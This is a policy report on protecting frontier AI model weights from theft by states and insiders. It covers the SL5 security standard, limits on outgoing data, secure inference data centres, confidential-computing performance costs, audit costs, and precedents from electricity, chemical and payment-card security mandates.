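In a side-channel attack, a spy measures a chip's power use or the faint signals it gives off. These vary with the numbers the chip is processing, so the spy can work backwards to a secret such as an encryption key. A thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights could then decrypt it. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such attacks, but independent researchers struggle to check because the designs are secret.

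Shielding and filtered power supplies weaken the signals. RAND's SL5 benchmark requires artificial noise and the same response time for every answer, so that an observer learns nothing from the delay. Questions that could be answered quickly therefore take as long as the slow ones.

Ganji (2025), in *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators*, also describes fault attacks, in which someone deliberately disturbs a chip so that its errors reveal secrets. Some cryptographic methods let a chip compute on data without decrypting it, but Ganji finds that these methods need a lot of extra computation and that physical attacks remain possible even with encryption.

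Attackers can also tamper with equipment before the operator installs it. IAPS says this threat applies to cables, cooling and power systems as well as chips. It considers Chinese components especially risky, though equipment from elsewhere may be vulnerable too. RAND cites a USB cable that costs only $180 and can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

Inspecting a sample of the equipment can catch widespread tampering but will probably miss a few altered parts. If an attacker changes 10 chips in a shipment of 100,000 and the buyer examines 1,000 at random, the buyer will miss all 10 about 90 per cent of the time. A better defence is to prevent tampering by tracking parts from factory to site and using chips that resist alteration. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, writes that the US government has sometimes withheld its own anti-tamper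 technology because it is sensitive. Nevo wants agencies to license or release what they can to chip makers.

Thieves inside the system still have to get the weights out. They might use the main network, where a large transfer may go unnoticed among legitimate traffic, or the management network. They might also use a covert channel, which sends data through something not designed for communication. For example, a compromised server could vary its radio emissions in a pattern that a receiver outside the room can read. Such channels are usually slow, so sending a file as large as a model could take a long time.

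### What the SL5 standard asks for

The Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, hosts the SL5 Task Force, which brings together government specialists and security staff from AI developers, data centre companies and chip suppliers. According to the institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice does not reach SL5, and on the present path AI will probably be able to automate AI research before any developer reaches that level.

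*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out 43 controls in 10 families, written as an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, and who work for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The standard is meant mainly for a developer that is close to automating its own research. Such a developer would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could afford to cut the model off from the internet.

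The developer would train and use the protected model on a closed network with no outside connections. Within that network, the machines that handle the weights would sit in "weight enclaves", each confined to a single facility. Only tested and signed code could run in an enclave, so researchers could not write programs there. They would experiment elsewhere on the closed network and send requests to the enclave. Traffic between sites would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one device would not expose the traffic.

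Data from outside would wait in a staging area while automated tools examined it for malicious content, and people would review what the tools flagged.

The buildings would follow parts of the US government's rules for rooms where officials handle highly sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, with no windows unless safety codes require them. Staff enter through two sets of interlocking doors, which stop anyone from slipping in behind them. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones stay outside. The room blocks radio signals, and the racks that process the protected models need further shielding that cuts signals to one ten-billionth of their power (100 decibels).

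Thiergart and colleagues also want each accelerator, rather than the server it is plugged into, to control the encryption and isolation that confidential computing provides, so that these protections still work if an intruder takes over the server. Accelerators on sale when they wrote did not have that much control. Memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depends on the server's main processor. Vendors also generally do not promise that their commercial products will withstand physical attacks.

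This limits what confidential computing can do at present. Anthropic reasonably describes it as one part of a broader effort to protect its models. Even a chip that runs only approved operations could leak data if an attacker combined several harmless-looking operations in the right order. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the chip could enforce a fixed order, or that developers could merge the operations into larger programs and check each program for leaks.

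Every job would have one of five sensitivity levels. All staff would complete a private version of the form that the US government uses for security clearances, and people in the top two levels and their referees would also be interviewed. The company would repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at the highest level could enter the protected area without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be there at all times. Sensitive operations on the weights would need approval from two people, including at least one from the highest level.

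### Why the standard starts with slow work

Version 0.1 mainly covers measures that take years to prepare. A chip maker has to include security features before it finalises the design, and adding radio shielding to a finished building is much harder than building it in. A company also needs time to recruit and vet enough people. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

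This is a sensible order of work, but it leaves the draft unsuitable as a mandate for now. It omits many ordinary controls that an SL5 site would need, which a later version will take from the Pentagon's rules for cloud services that hold secret data. It also leaves some important questions open:

- Private companies may not be able to vet their staff well enough, and laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely they can monitor them.
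- Current tools for detecting malicious data are inadequate against sophisticated attackers, and nobody knows whether researchers will find much better ones.
- Encryption may not adequately protect a long-distance connection from the most capable states.
- Suitable accelerators may not arrive in time.
- A company's own security chief would certify its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how much assurance that would give.

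Legislators could help with some of these problems. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that new legal authority, classified contracts or information-sharing might give companies better vetting than they can arrange alone. Without such help, a government that made SL5 compulsory would be asking companies to catch foreign agents using only the records private employers can lawfully see. Certification is easier to fix, because a law could require an independent inspector. No law can guarantee a breakthrough in detecting malicious data, so legislators who mandate SL5 would have to accept that part of the defence may fail.

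### Limiting what can leave

The size of model weights is a great advantage to the defender. IAPS calls them "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorise or dictate a file of a terabyte or more. An operator can therefore make theft very slow by limiting how much data leaves the site each second.

If a file contains S bytes and the limit is r bytes per second, copying it out takes S/r seconds. One terabyte is 10¹² bytes, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second carries 1.25 × 10⁹ bytes per second, so copying out a one-terabyte file takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. The table also covers the case where the thief can compress the file to a quarter of its size.

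| Limit on outgoing data | 1 terabyte | Compressed to 250 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1 megabyte per second | 12 days | 3 days |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 3 years | 9½ months |

Under the strictest limit on outgoing data, stealing the uncompressed model takes so long that the developer may well have replaced it before the theft finishes. The limit works even against methods that nobody has foreseen because, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes.

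Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that an intruder who controls the servers cannot raise it. Limits of this general kind are already in use at Anthropic, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that compression makes theft through a limited connection more practical. A thief may accept a lower-quality model to get a smaller file, so operators should base the limit on the smallest version worth stealing. They should also count every site that holds a copy, because a thief with access to ten sites could take a different tenth of the file from each. At 10 kilobytes per second per site, the thief would have the full terabyte in less than four months.

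A site that serves the public has to send out far more than 10 kilobytes per second. If it sends 100 million text answers a day, each of 3,000 bytes, it sends 300 gigabytes a day. At that rate, a thief could copy out a terabyte in just over three days, but using the whole connection would cut off every customer. A thief trying to avoid notice might use only 1 per cent of it, and the theft would then take about 11 months.

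The operator can slow a theft further by compressing the answers, since text usually compresses much better than weights do. If it shrank them to a tenth of their size and lowered the limit to match, the quiet theft would take about nine years. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also describes a more drastic arrangement, in which a weaker model outside the protected area sends the strongest model short questions and writes the full reply to the customer itself. If 10 bits per customer were enough, the strong model would send out only 125 megabytes a day, and stealing a terabyte would take 22 years even if the thief used the entire connection.

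Nobody has shown that every kind of customer would accept such answers. Images and video are also a problem, because a 1-megabyte picture uses as much of the allowance as 333 of the example's text answers.

A careful thief might hide stolen model weights inside normal-looking answers, so that no customer noticed anything missing. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes checking the answers themselves and blocking any outgoing message that does not match an incoming request. Blocking unmatched messages is simple, but a thief posing as a customer could still send requests to collect the weights.

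When two data centres train one model together, they must exchange updates to its weights, which can be about as large as the weights themselves. If each site sent 1 terabyte of updates every minute, the connection would carry about 17 gigabytes per second, and a thief with access to it could copy weights of that size in a minute. Limiting the connection to 10 kilobytes per second would slow the theft to about three years, but each exchange would take just as long.

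This is why Thiergart and colleagues confine each enclave to one facility and require staff to carry larger transfers on encrypted drives. They suggest that some kinds of training might work with one such exchange a day, but call the idea speculative. A developer that depends on fast links between distant sites would have to change how it trains its models or accept weaker protection.

RAND's experts disagreed sharply over such limits in 2024. Some thought they would be extremely useful and hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm it. Either group could be right, depending on the site. A strict limit is practical for an isolated research site or a text service that compresses its answers, but it could stop a video service or a linked training run from working.

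Even a very strict limit on network traffic leaves other thefts possible. An encryption key can be as short as 32 bytes, and at 10 kilobytes per second a thief could send out an engineer's two-page summary of a new training method in about a second. Someone could also carry a drive out of the door, so the guards and paired staff would still be necessary.

### A data centre that only runs finished models

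A site that only runs finished models (inference) is much easier to protect than one that trains them, because training needs enormous internal traffic and constant software changes. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a purpose-built SL5 facility for inference. Its approach is closer to the factory-like design in Comer and Young's slides than to the SL5 overlay.

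The design divides the system into partitions, so that an intruder who takes over one does not automatically control the rest. One-way links called data diodes connect them. A typical diode is an optical cable with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so data cannot travel backwards, whatever software is running. The receiver cannot request a lost message again, so the sender has to include spare data or send messages more than once. A site that handles queries needs one path in and another out. The outgoing path could still carry stolen weights, so the operator would have to limit or inspect what passed through it.

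RAND's researchers would use formal methods for the most important components, including the rules for passing data between partitions. An ordinary test tries a large number of inputs, while a formal proof covers every possible input. It could show, for example, that a component never passes on a message longer than 2,000 bytes. But the proof applies to the component as the designers described it, and a tampered chip may behave differently. The researchers try to narrow this gap by working from the overall concept down to the individual circuits and leaving out any feature the site doesn't need.

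The software is also fixed, which gives intruders little chance to introduce their own code but prevents the operator from quickly adding a feature or repairing a flaw. Limited connections rule out many popular products, such as an assistant that searches the web or works on a customer's files all day. Strict limits on physical access slow maintenance. RAND therefore recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The restrictions could suit an intelligence analyst who needs reliable answers from an unchanging model, but probably not a company that releases a new version every few weeks.

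The researchers argue that such sites can be built today with proven technology. This need not contradict RAND's 2024 view that SL5 was out of reach, because the new design covers much less than a developer's whole operation. Nevo made a similar distinction in 2025, writing that no existing facility or plan could both fully use the most advanced models and defend them against the most capable states. The 2026 design gives up some of that use to improve the defence. It is still a proposal, and its designers recommend detailed engineering and prototypes next.

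A smaller device could apply some of the same ideas inside an ordinary data centre. In 2024 RAND recommended developing a hardware module that would hold the weights and let software interact with them only through a narrow interface. *AI Security Priorities* ranked a tamper-proof module of this kind eighth in importance among its proposals, and confidential computing fourth. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems came first, so its experts evidently do not expect engineering alone to solve the problem.

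Nevo would begin with small government-backed inference sites, where engineers could test the defences and train staff before building a full-scale SL5 facility. These sites could also house a model that proved more dangerous than expected after training. Nevo also proposes that the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every three months to test their security. The attackers could use undisclosed software flaws, break into buildings and borrow employees' credentials. Operators would have to fix any critical weaknesses quickly.

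## What strict security would cost

Nobody appears to have published a full cost estimate for bringing a commercial AI data centre up to SL3, SL4 or SL5. Nevo comes closest, writing that full-scale, government-owned SL5 sites would need tens of billions of dollars. But an ordinary large AI data centre already costs that much, so the figure doesn't show how much would go on security.

Anyone estimating the cost of strict security has to piece it together from four parts: construction and equipment, lost computing performance, slower research, and audits. Researchers have measured some of the lost performance carefully, but there is almost no evidence on slower research, which could be the largest part.

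### Construction and equipment

A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $35–60 billion to build and about $1 billion a year to run, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026). Much of the uncertainty is about the chips. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that Bernstein analysts estimated about $35 billion, while Nvidia said $50–60 billion. Bernstein thought Nvidia's figure was probably for later generations of chips. Foxconn's chairman expects a site with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips to cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

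The table shows how much security would add to each of these prices if it raised them by 1, 5 or 10 per cent. The percentages are assumptions, because no source gives a figure.

| Assumed premium | $35 billion site | $47 billion site | $60 billion site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $350 million | $470 million | $600 million |
| 5% | $1.75 billion | $2.35 billion | $3 billion |
| 10% | $3.5 billion | $4.7 billion | $6 billion |

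Foxconn's figures give some idea of which row is realistic. The site would hold up to 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, or $32.4 billion in all. That leaves $14.6 billion for the building, power, cooling and everything else. If shielding, thicker walls and guarded entrances increased this non-rack spending by 10 per cent, they would add about $1.5 billion, or 3 per cent of the $47 billion total. To add 10 per cent to the total, they would have to increase non-rack spending by about a third, unless more secure chips also cost more.

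### Lost computing performance

Confidential computing has the best performance data of all the controls. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares performance on the same work with the protection on and off, using one machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips. In the table, a long answer is about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) and a short one about 250.

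| Test | Loss with the protection on |
|---|---|
| Large model on eight chips, long answers | About 3% of output |
| Same model on four chips, long answers | About 1.5% of output |
| Same model on eight chips, short answers | About 14% of output |
| Small model on one chip, standard software | 34–39% of output |
| Larger model on one chip, modified software | Under 1% in the main test, 6.5% at worst |
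| Training on eight chips, 16-bit numbers | 10–13% more time |
| Training on eight chips, 8-bit numbers | 24% more time |

The losses vary so much because the protection slows communication but hardly slows the arithmetic. Each instruction that the server's main processor sends to an accelerator takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test with widely used software, each step in writing an answer needed about 185 instructions, which added a little over 2 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5, and output fell by a third. Engineers can avoid most of this slowdown by bundling the instructions. In an artificial test, full bundling cut it from 141 per cent to 4 per cent.

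Traffic between accelerators also slows down, and better software can't remove this slowdown. Splitting a model across fewer chips reduces the traffic, which is why the four-chip test slowed down less than the eight-chip one. The protection does not increase power use, and it takes up less than half a per cent of each chip's memory.

If Foxconn's site lost 3 per cent of its output, the operator would need about 3.1 per cent more racks to make up for it, at a cost of $1 billion. A 35 per cent loss would require 54 per cent more racks, costing over $17 billion. An industry group could therefore quote a very high figure and a vendor a very low one, both based on honest measurements.

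Yin and Wang (2026) found in *The Serialized Bridge* that Nvidia's B300 chips lost 13–27 per cent of their output when answering requests. Changing one software setting recovered 57 per cent of the loss in one kind of test. A larger change recovered up to 92 per cent, but Yin and Wang did not have time to repeat that result on the B300. Many of their figures come from single runs, so the figures are better evidence of a large effect than of its exact size.

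They also found that the same software lost about 10 per cent on a slower chip and about 26 per cent on the B300. The faster chip finishes its arithmetic sooner, but the encrypted connection doesn't speed up to match. The percentage loss could therefore grow as chips improve unless the connection improves too.

Operators will also need spare capacity for busy periods. In tests on Nvidia's older H100 chip, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that the larger of two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when confidential computing was on.

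A reasonable estimate of the loss is 1–3 per cent for a skilled operator whose customers want long answers, and 13–27 per cent for one that has done less tuning. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which would benefit if buyers thought the loss was small. So would Nvidia, which reports a similarly low figure. But Asad and Grunseid also published the settings that produce large losses, which makes their low figure more believable.

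None of these tests shows how the protection would affect a full-scale training run. Asad and Grunseid trained on a single machine, while developers train on thousands. With the protection on, network cards cannot read an accelerator's memory directly, so data travelling between machines has to take a slower route through the main processor. Nobody seems to have published measurements of how much this slows training at scale, so legislators could only guess whether the 10–13 per cent figure applies to a cluster of 50,000 chips.

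### Slower research

Strict security slows research when people have to wait for permission or give up tools they normally use. Under the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, researchers could not write and run code interactively on the machines that hold protected weights. Confidential computing is a smaller nuisance. It deliberately disables some of the tools engineers use to find where a program is losing time, which makes it harder to tune programs to keep the performance loss low.

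No source gives a percentage for the slowdown, and a single percentage might mislead. Suppose a security review adds one day to each of 50 experiments. The project finishes one day late if the experiments can run side by side, but 50 days late if each depends on the result of the one before.

The cost also depends on whether the chips can run other jobs during the reviews. Foxconn expects electricity for its site to cost $1.3 billion a year and hardware depreciation to cost about six times as much, or about $21 million a day. If the reviews left a tenth of the site idle for 50 days, the developer would waste about $107 million. If those chips ran other jobs, it would waste very little, but the research would still be late. Being two months behind a competitor could cost far more than the idle chips, and there is no public figure for that either.

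Researchers could still run experiments without access to the weights before their code had passed full human review. This should help with early ideas, but not with work that needs direct access to the strongest model's weights, such as studying the model's inner workings.

A trial could measure the delay by giving two similar teams the same project, with one working under SL5 rules. Nevo's proposed pilot sites would not show how SL5 affects a developer's research, because they would run finished models and not carry out the main stage of training.

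### Audits and paperwork

Governments have published much better figures for compliance. The US Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) requires contractors to prove that they protect sensitive but unclassified information. Level 2 checks security measures that many contractors already had to have. Level 3 adds measures against well-resourced attackers, such as state hackers, and applies to only a few firms. The department published these estimates in the Federal Register (2024):

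| Cost per firm | Small firm | Larger firm |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 certification, over three years | $104,670 | $117,768 |
| Level 3 equipment, software and labour, once | $2.7 million | $21.1 million |
| Level 3 upkeep, each year | $490,000 | $4.12 million |
| Level 3 assessment, over three years | $12,802 | $44,445 |

The Level 2 figure excludes the cost of the security measures themselves, because earlier rules had already required contractors to install them by the end of 2017. An AI developer that had none of these measures in place would pay much more.

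Over three years, a larger firm at Level 3 would spend about $33.5 million on equipment and upkeep and about $160,000 on assessments, so assessments make up less than 1 per cent of the total. The department optimistically assumed that every firm would pass first time, but even several repeat assessments would hardly change that share. Its figures are for ordinary company networks, so they are a poor guide to the cost of securing an AI data centre.

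The whole programme costs about $4 billion a year, according to the US Government Accountability Office. That averages about $18,000 a year for each of the roughly 220,000 companies in the defence supply chain, though most of them would need only the lower levels.

Cost data for FedRAMP, the federal cloud-vetting programme, are less consistent. In GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), eight providers estimated that they had each spent between $300,000 and $3.7 million to get an authorisation. One that reported $367,000 had counted only the outside assessor, while a small business that reported $3 million had also counted staff, contractors and system upgrades. Federal Times (2016) gave an average of $2.25 million, plus $1 million a year for monitoring, but this came from only four providers. FedRAMP has proposed collecting the cost and hours of each assessment, which would make future comparisons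 more reliable.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that auditing an advanced AI developer would cost $300,000–600,000 at the lowest of four levels of assurance and several million dollars a year at the highest, though it says these figures are very uncertain. Even $5 million a year would be 0.5 per cent of the running cost of a one-gigawatt site.

Delays in security audits could cost a data centre more than the audits themselves. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt US data centre more than $500 million over its life. If the loss builds up evenly, each week of delay would cost nearly $10 million. Cloud providers told GAO that they had struggled to get timely answers during FedRAMP reviews, and an AI mandate with too few inspectors could cause similar delays. To keep costs down, a government should therefore probably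 focus more on hiring inspectors than on shortening forms.

### Building security in or adding it later

IAPS argues that including security features from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding them later, and sometimes necessary. This is easy to believe about a building, because adding radio shielding later means opening finished walls and moving machines, and the site may have to close during the work. But no source gives a figure for the saving. Nevo wants the government to study how well existing sites could be converted, so even supporters of SL5 don't regard the question as settled.

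Whether building protection early pays also depends on how likely the site is to need it. Suppose shielding costs $500 million during construction, while adding it later costs $1 billion and closes a one-gigawatt site for 60 days. If Carnegie's estimate scales up with the size of the site, and a closure costs as much per day as a late opening, the closure costs another $820 million. Adding the shielding later then costs $1.82 billion in total. Building it early has the lower expected cost if the chance of needing it is above 500/1,820, or about 27 per cent.

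The construction and conversion costs here are invented, but the method shows why not every site should build in strict security from the start. A data centre that might train a model of great military value could easily pass the 27 per cent test, while one that runs customer-service chatbots probably wouldn't.

Chips are different from walls because operators replace them anyway. Foxconn's figures suggest that a site writes off its racks in about four years, so an operator could add better chip security at the next replacement without an extra shutdown. However, the chip maker first needs years to design the features. A rule that gave chip makers early notice could therefore save more money than one that required operators to refit their current machines.

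Operators can also prepare a building for SL5 now and convert it later. They might leave space for a second set of doors, put the most sensitive racks in a separate room, and choose floors that can carry the weight of shielding. This would cost much less than full SL5 construction and keep the conversion manageable.

### Rules for technology that is still changing

Opponents of an early mandate worry that it would lock in immature technology, and work on confidential computing gives them good evidence. Asad and Grunseid cut a performance loss of more than a third to under 1 per cent on a single chip by changing the software, and those changes were not yet standard in the products operators use. A new hardware standard should also let accelerators and network cards join the protected area directly, which would remove the slow detour between machines. A rule that prescribed the exact 2026 arrangement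 might force operators to keep using the detour after better equipment arrived.

Some checks that a rule might require aren't available yet. Yin and Wang found that a customer who rents several linked B300 chips can verify the chips but not the software that controls the connections between them. An operator can't comply with a requirement to prove that every component is genuine if the product offers no way to do so.

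However, many security measures are mature. Access logs, background checks, locked rooms and two-person approval will still be useful when the chips next change. RAND also considers the technology needed for its inference-only design to be proven. The objection therefore applies only to some controls, and a legislature could mandate the mature ones without waiting for the rest.

A rule could avoid locking operators into current technology by requiring an outcome. For example, it could require that an administrator with full control of a server be unable to read the weights on it, and leave the method to the operator. The operator could use today's confidential computing and replace it later without a change in the law. To check compliance, an inspector could give a test team administrator access and see what it can steal.

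Outcome-based rules become harder to enforce as the attacker becomes stronger. A foreign intelligence service with several years might steal weights that a good test team failed to steal in a month. Companies also know less about what they have to build, so a cautious one may overspend and a careless one may claim that a cheap method is good enough.

Governments can also phase in the rules. The Defense Department is introducing CMMC in four phases over three years, partly so that there will be enough assessors, and firms may have 180 days to fix some shortcomings. In 2021, before enforcement began, it also cut the original five levels to three. Phasing gives everyone time to prepare and officials time to notice mistakes, but delay alone doesn't fix a bad requirement, so the rules also need a scheduled review.

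CMMC cites particular editions of NIST's documents. Companies therefore know exactly what to build, but the department has to change the rule before it can require a newer edition. An AI rule could let companies use either the cited edition or a newer one, so that nobody has to install outdated equipment just to pass an audit.

Buildings and chip designs are the hardest cases because they take the longest to change, which makes both late rules and mistaken early rules expensive. The safest early requirements for them are probably those that allow for later changes, such as space for shielding or a plan for replacing chips.

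### Effects on small firms

CMMC Level 2 certification costs a small firm nearly as much as a larger one, so it takes up a greater share of the small firm's revenue. Spread over three years, the cost comes to 1.7 per cent of annual revenue for a company with sales of $2 million, but only 0.002 per cent for one with sales of $2 billion. At Level 1, where firms assess themselves, the US Department of Defense expects a small firm to pay $5,977 a year and a larger one $4,042. Small firms often lack their own specialists, so they have to hire more expensive outside help.

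The SBA Office of Advocacy, a federal office for small businesses, formally raised concerns about the proposed CMMC rule (*DOD Issues Final CMMC Rule*, 2024). The Defense Department accepted that the rule would significantly affect many small firms. It introduced the rule slowly partly to limit their costs, according to Friedman's *DOD considers costs for small businesses to comply with CMMC AQ requirements* (2025).

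Lower tiers cost much less. Some firms at CMMC Level 2 may assess themselves, which costs a small firm $37,196 over three years, about a third of the price of outside certification. An AI mandate could exempt most developers altogether, since proposals for the strictest protection mostly concern companies with very large training runs or revenues. A company that can afford to train one of the most powerful models can afford a $5 million audit, but it may find it harder to pay 10 per cent more for construction, especially if it is competing with a much richer firm.

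A growing company near the boundary between tiers might hold back to avoid the next level. Tiers are also hard to apply to suppliers. CMMC requirements pass down to subcontractors according to the information they handle, but a firm that services an AI data centre's cooling may hold no secrets and still be able to shut the site down. An AI rule would need to consider the systems suppliers can control as well as the information they handle.

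Small developers could also rent space in a shared secure site. Nevo's proposed SL5 facilities might be able to offer this, because public-private partnerships would run them, much like the US national laboratories. However, the proposal does not mention renting to small developers. If security added $2.35 billion to the cost of a site and a developer used 1 per cent of the site, its share would be $23.5 million over the site's life. That is a lot for a start-up, but far less than the cost of building its own. A shared site would also be a more attractive target, and small developers would depend on whoever decides who may use it.

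### Effects on where companies build

People who argue that a mandate would drive data centres abroad assume that security costs matter a great deal when companies choose a location. In the Carnegie Endowment's model, the time it takes to get power matters most, with energy prices and tax incentives less important. At Foxconn's price, a 100-megawatt site costs about $4.7 billion. A 1 per cent security premium would be $47 million, about what the owner would lose by opening five weeks late. A 5 per cent premium would equal the loss from a delay of less than six months, and a 10 per cent premium the loss from just over eleven months.

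A modest premium is therefore unlikely to make a company leave a country where it can get power quickly. A rule that delayed the opening of every site by a year would be a much stronger reason to go. Some construction will move anyway, since IAPS and Brookings both cite limited domestic capacity as a reason to build overseas.

A government can also remove much of the incentive to move abroad by applying the rule to its developers wherever they keep their model weights. A US developer would face the same duty in Texas and Abu Dhabi. Foreign developers would still be exempt and could use the savings to charge less, so the rule would do more to keep construction in the country than to keep domestic developers competitive.

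Faster permits in return for security could offset this cost. Opening a 100-megawatt site six months earlier would gain its owner more than $250 million, slightly more than a 5 per cent premium would cost.

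## Whether security mandates have worked in other industries

The US government and some industry bodies have imposed security standards on power companies, chemical plants, shops and defence contractors. The results show fairly clearly that many firms fall short of the standards when nobody independent checks, but it is much harder to tell whether the standards reduced successful attacks.

Mitch and colleagues based their four governance models for AI on these precedents. They say they studied seven regimes, though one of their tables lists eight. They could not conclude which approach gives the best security, because too little data is public on how well the regulated firms' defences work. They therefore mostly compare ways to get firms to comply.

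A firm complies with a security standard if it meets every requirement when it is audited, and it is secure if the attackers it faces can't get in. A compliant firm may still lose its data to an attack that the standard's writers never considered, while a careless firm may go years without a breach because nobody has tried to attack it. A certificate is some evidence of security, but how much depends on the standard and the audit.

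### What a mandate needs

Mitch and colleagues identify four elements that every regime needs, and find that when one is weak, fewer firms comply and gaps in security are more common. The body in charge must have institutional capacity, meaning legal powers, expertise and enough staff. It also needs security requirements that set out what firms must achieve, a way to verify compliance, and a way to enforce the requirements when firms fall short.

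For years, American regulators have lacked the staff to enforce security rules in health care. HIPAA, the federal law that protects patients' records, covers more than a million organisations. Between 2010 and 2023 the number of investigators enforcing it fell by 30 per cent, while breaches and complaints rose sharply. At one point there were only 60 investigators, or about one for every 17,000 organisations. Long delays at FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use, led some agencies to use services it had not approved.

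Regulators tend to give a firm time to fix a fault and save fines for serious, repeated or wilful failures. This encourages firms to admit problems, but it can also reward waiting. For example, if a control costs $1 million a year and the fine for not having it is $5 million, a firm that cares only about money will install the control when it expects to be fined more than once every five years. But if a first offence brings only a warning and a deadline, the firm may save money by waiting for the warning before it installs the control.

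The four mandates below divide these jobs differently.

| Industry | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (NERC CIP) | An industry body, with federal approval | Auditors working under that body | Large daily fines |
| Chemical plants (CFATS, until 2023) | The Department of Homeland Security | Government inspectors | Daily fines, closure |
| Payment cards (PCI DSS) | A council that the card companies set up | Private assessors, automated scans, merchants themselves | Fines through the merchant's bank, loss of card payments |
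| Defence contractors (DFARS and CMMC) | The Defense Department, using NIST's requirements | Mostly the contractors themselves | Loss of contracts, damages for false claims |

### Electricity

In 1965 a power failure that began in Ontario blacked out more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. The industry then set up what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to run voluntary reliability standards. Some companies did not fully comply, and NERC itself asked for legal powers. Congress granted those powers in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history.

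Industry committees draft the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has to approve them, and the companies that run the main grid must follow them. A 2005 law allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. In 2019 NERC fined one group of companies $10 million for 127 violations of the standards.

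Power companies had an unusually strong reason to want rules for one another, because they share electricity when demand is high and one careless company can destabilise the rest. AI developers depend on one another less directly, mainly through shared suppliers.

Industry involvement may have made the standards less demanding. In a 2019 review that Mitch and colleagues cite, GAO found that the standards did not fully cover the practices in NIST's general cybersecurity guidance. A company could therefore comply and still lack protections that the government recommended. Blackouts caused by hackers are also too rare for a useful comparison of their number before and after the standards. The case is good evidence that a voluntary standard may need legal force, but it provides little evidence of how much safer the grid became.

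### Chemical plants

More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) applied to sites that held more than a set quantity of certain dangerous chemicals. The standards listed 18 outcomes, such as deterring theft, controlling access and securing computer systems, and let each site choose how to achieve them. Each site wrote a security plan, which government inspectors reviewed and helped improve. Officials could fine a site for each day of violation or, in serious cases, order it to close.

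Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university laboratory that stores dangerous chemicals. A rule requiring a fence would make little sense on an open campus, where locks and access checks on one building would do more good. But if firms write their own security plans, inspectors have to judge whether each plan is good enough, and two inspectors may disagree. Small firms may also lack anyone who can write a sound plan.

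Outcome-based rules are supposed to stay relevant longer than detailed ones, but firms also need guidance on what the outcomes mean in practice. GAO found in 2020 that the Department of Homeland Security had not reviewed or updated its cybersecurity guidance for high-risk chemical facilities in more than ten years, and some firms said the guidance was no longer relevant to them.

Congress let the legal authority for the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) expire in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce them. The inspectors who collected information on site security also stopped visiting, so researchers lack the data to use the lapse as a natural experiment and compare security at the same sites before and after.

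### Payment cards

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) was a response to widespread card fraud. Its 12 requirements are detailed, which is practical because shops, banks and payment processors handle much the same data in similar ways. A firm that can't follow a requirement as written may use another method if it can show that the method is equally secure.

Large merchants undergo a yearly assessment, while smaller ones mostly fill in a questionnaire. Approved companies also scan merchants' systems from outside for known flaws. The card networks enforce the standard through their contracts with banks. They can fine a merchant's bank, which usually passes the fine on to the merchant. A merchant that ignores the rules may also lose the ability to take cards.

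Mitch and colleagues say that enforcement in both electricity and payment cards depends on powers that government has authorised. That is clearly true of electricity, but the card networks' power seems to come mainly from their contracts and because few shops can do without them. An industry scheme for AI could have similar power if chip makers or large cloud providers refused to serve uncertified developers, but they would be turning away some of their best customers.

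The scans are a weak point. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), cited by Mitch and colleagues, built an online shop with 35 flaws that they could switch on and off, then paid for scans of it. None of the six scanners fully followed the industry's guidelines, and some certified the shop while it still had major flaws. They then checked 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86 per cent had at least one violation that should have disqualified them. This is strong evidence that certificates were unreliable, although it does not show how many of the flaws thieves had used.

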